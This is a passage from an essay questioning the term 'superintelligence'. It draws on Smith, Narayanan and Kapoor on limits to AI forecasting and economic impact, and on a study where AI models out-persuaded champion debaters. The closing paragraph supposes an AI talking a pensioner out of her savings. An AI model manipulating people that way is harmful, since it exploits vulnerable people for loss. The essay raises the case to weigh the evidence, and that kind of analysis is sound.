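One explanation for this is bottlenecks like the ones in software. Another is that people already perform many tasks near the limit of what is possible. In a passage that Smith quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible, however good the forecaster, because the events are partly random.

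Smith adds the example of Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician. He writes that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. That may be because there isn't much more to know about where to have lunch.

Even if individual intelligence has such a ceiling, Smith sees three ways AI could still transform the economy. First, companies can build more of it whenever they like, which they can't do with people. Second, it could learn the many small tricks that make up a factory's know-how. Nobody at the German company Zeiss can fully explain how it makes such smooth mirrors, because each employee knows a different part of the technique. An AI connected to sensors throughout a rival's factory might find equally good tricks much faster than people would. Third, nature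 or society may contain patterns that are too complicated for a person to understand but regular enough for a machine to use, as seems to be true of language.

These three depend on cheap copies, fast processing and a large memory, and none needs a machine cleverer than Tao. The third is the most speculative, because language may be a special case. People have written down far more examples of sentences than of economic crises.

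Part of the puzzle also comes from calling these systems superintelligent. We would expect a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense to have changed far more, but these systems are excellent at mathematics and code and uneven elsewhere, so it is less surprising that they have left most jobs much as they were. Smith himself notes that long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago.

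### How the word misleads believers and sceptics

Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligent AI will cure Alzheimer's disease within a month of being turned on. The forecast seems safe as long as it includes the word "superintelligent", since the definition covers medicine. Without that word, the forecaster has to claim that the system will find a good drug, that researchers can tell within a month whether it stops a disease that develops over years, and that a factory can make enough of it in that same month. The first claim may well be true one day, but the second requires a quick test that reliably predicts the slow result, and someone would have to show that such a test exists.

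Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by concluding that current models lack general intelligence, since the models fail at things a child can do, and then assuming that they can't out-argue a skilled person. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues used also had uneven abilities, and newer ones have since surpassed several of them. They still outdid champion debaters, because a model doesn't have to be good at spatial puzzles to write a persuasive paragraph about immigration.

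The result doesn't fully match what either side expected. The AI beat people by too much for them to have been close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in a text conversation. But when it had to write as slowly and as briefly as they did, it could only match the best of them, so there is no sign here of a mysterious superhuman charm.

Limits, like abilities, don't automatically carry over from one task to another. An AI that can't forecast rain four months ahead might still be able to talk a pensioner out of her savings. To find out, we need evidence about people with savings to lose. The donation experiment doesn't provide it, because participants could give away at most £1.
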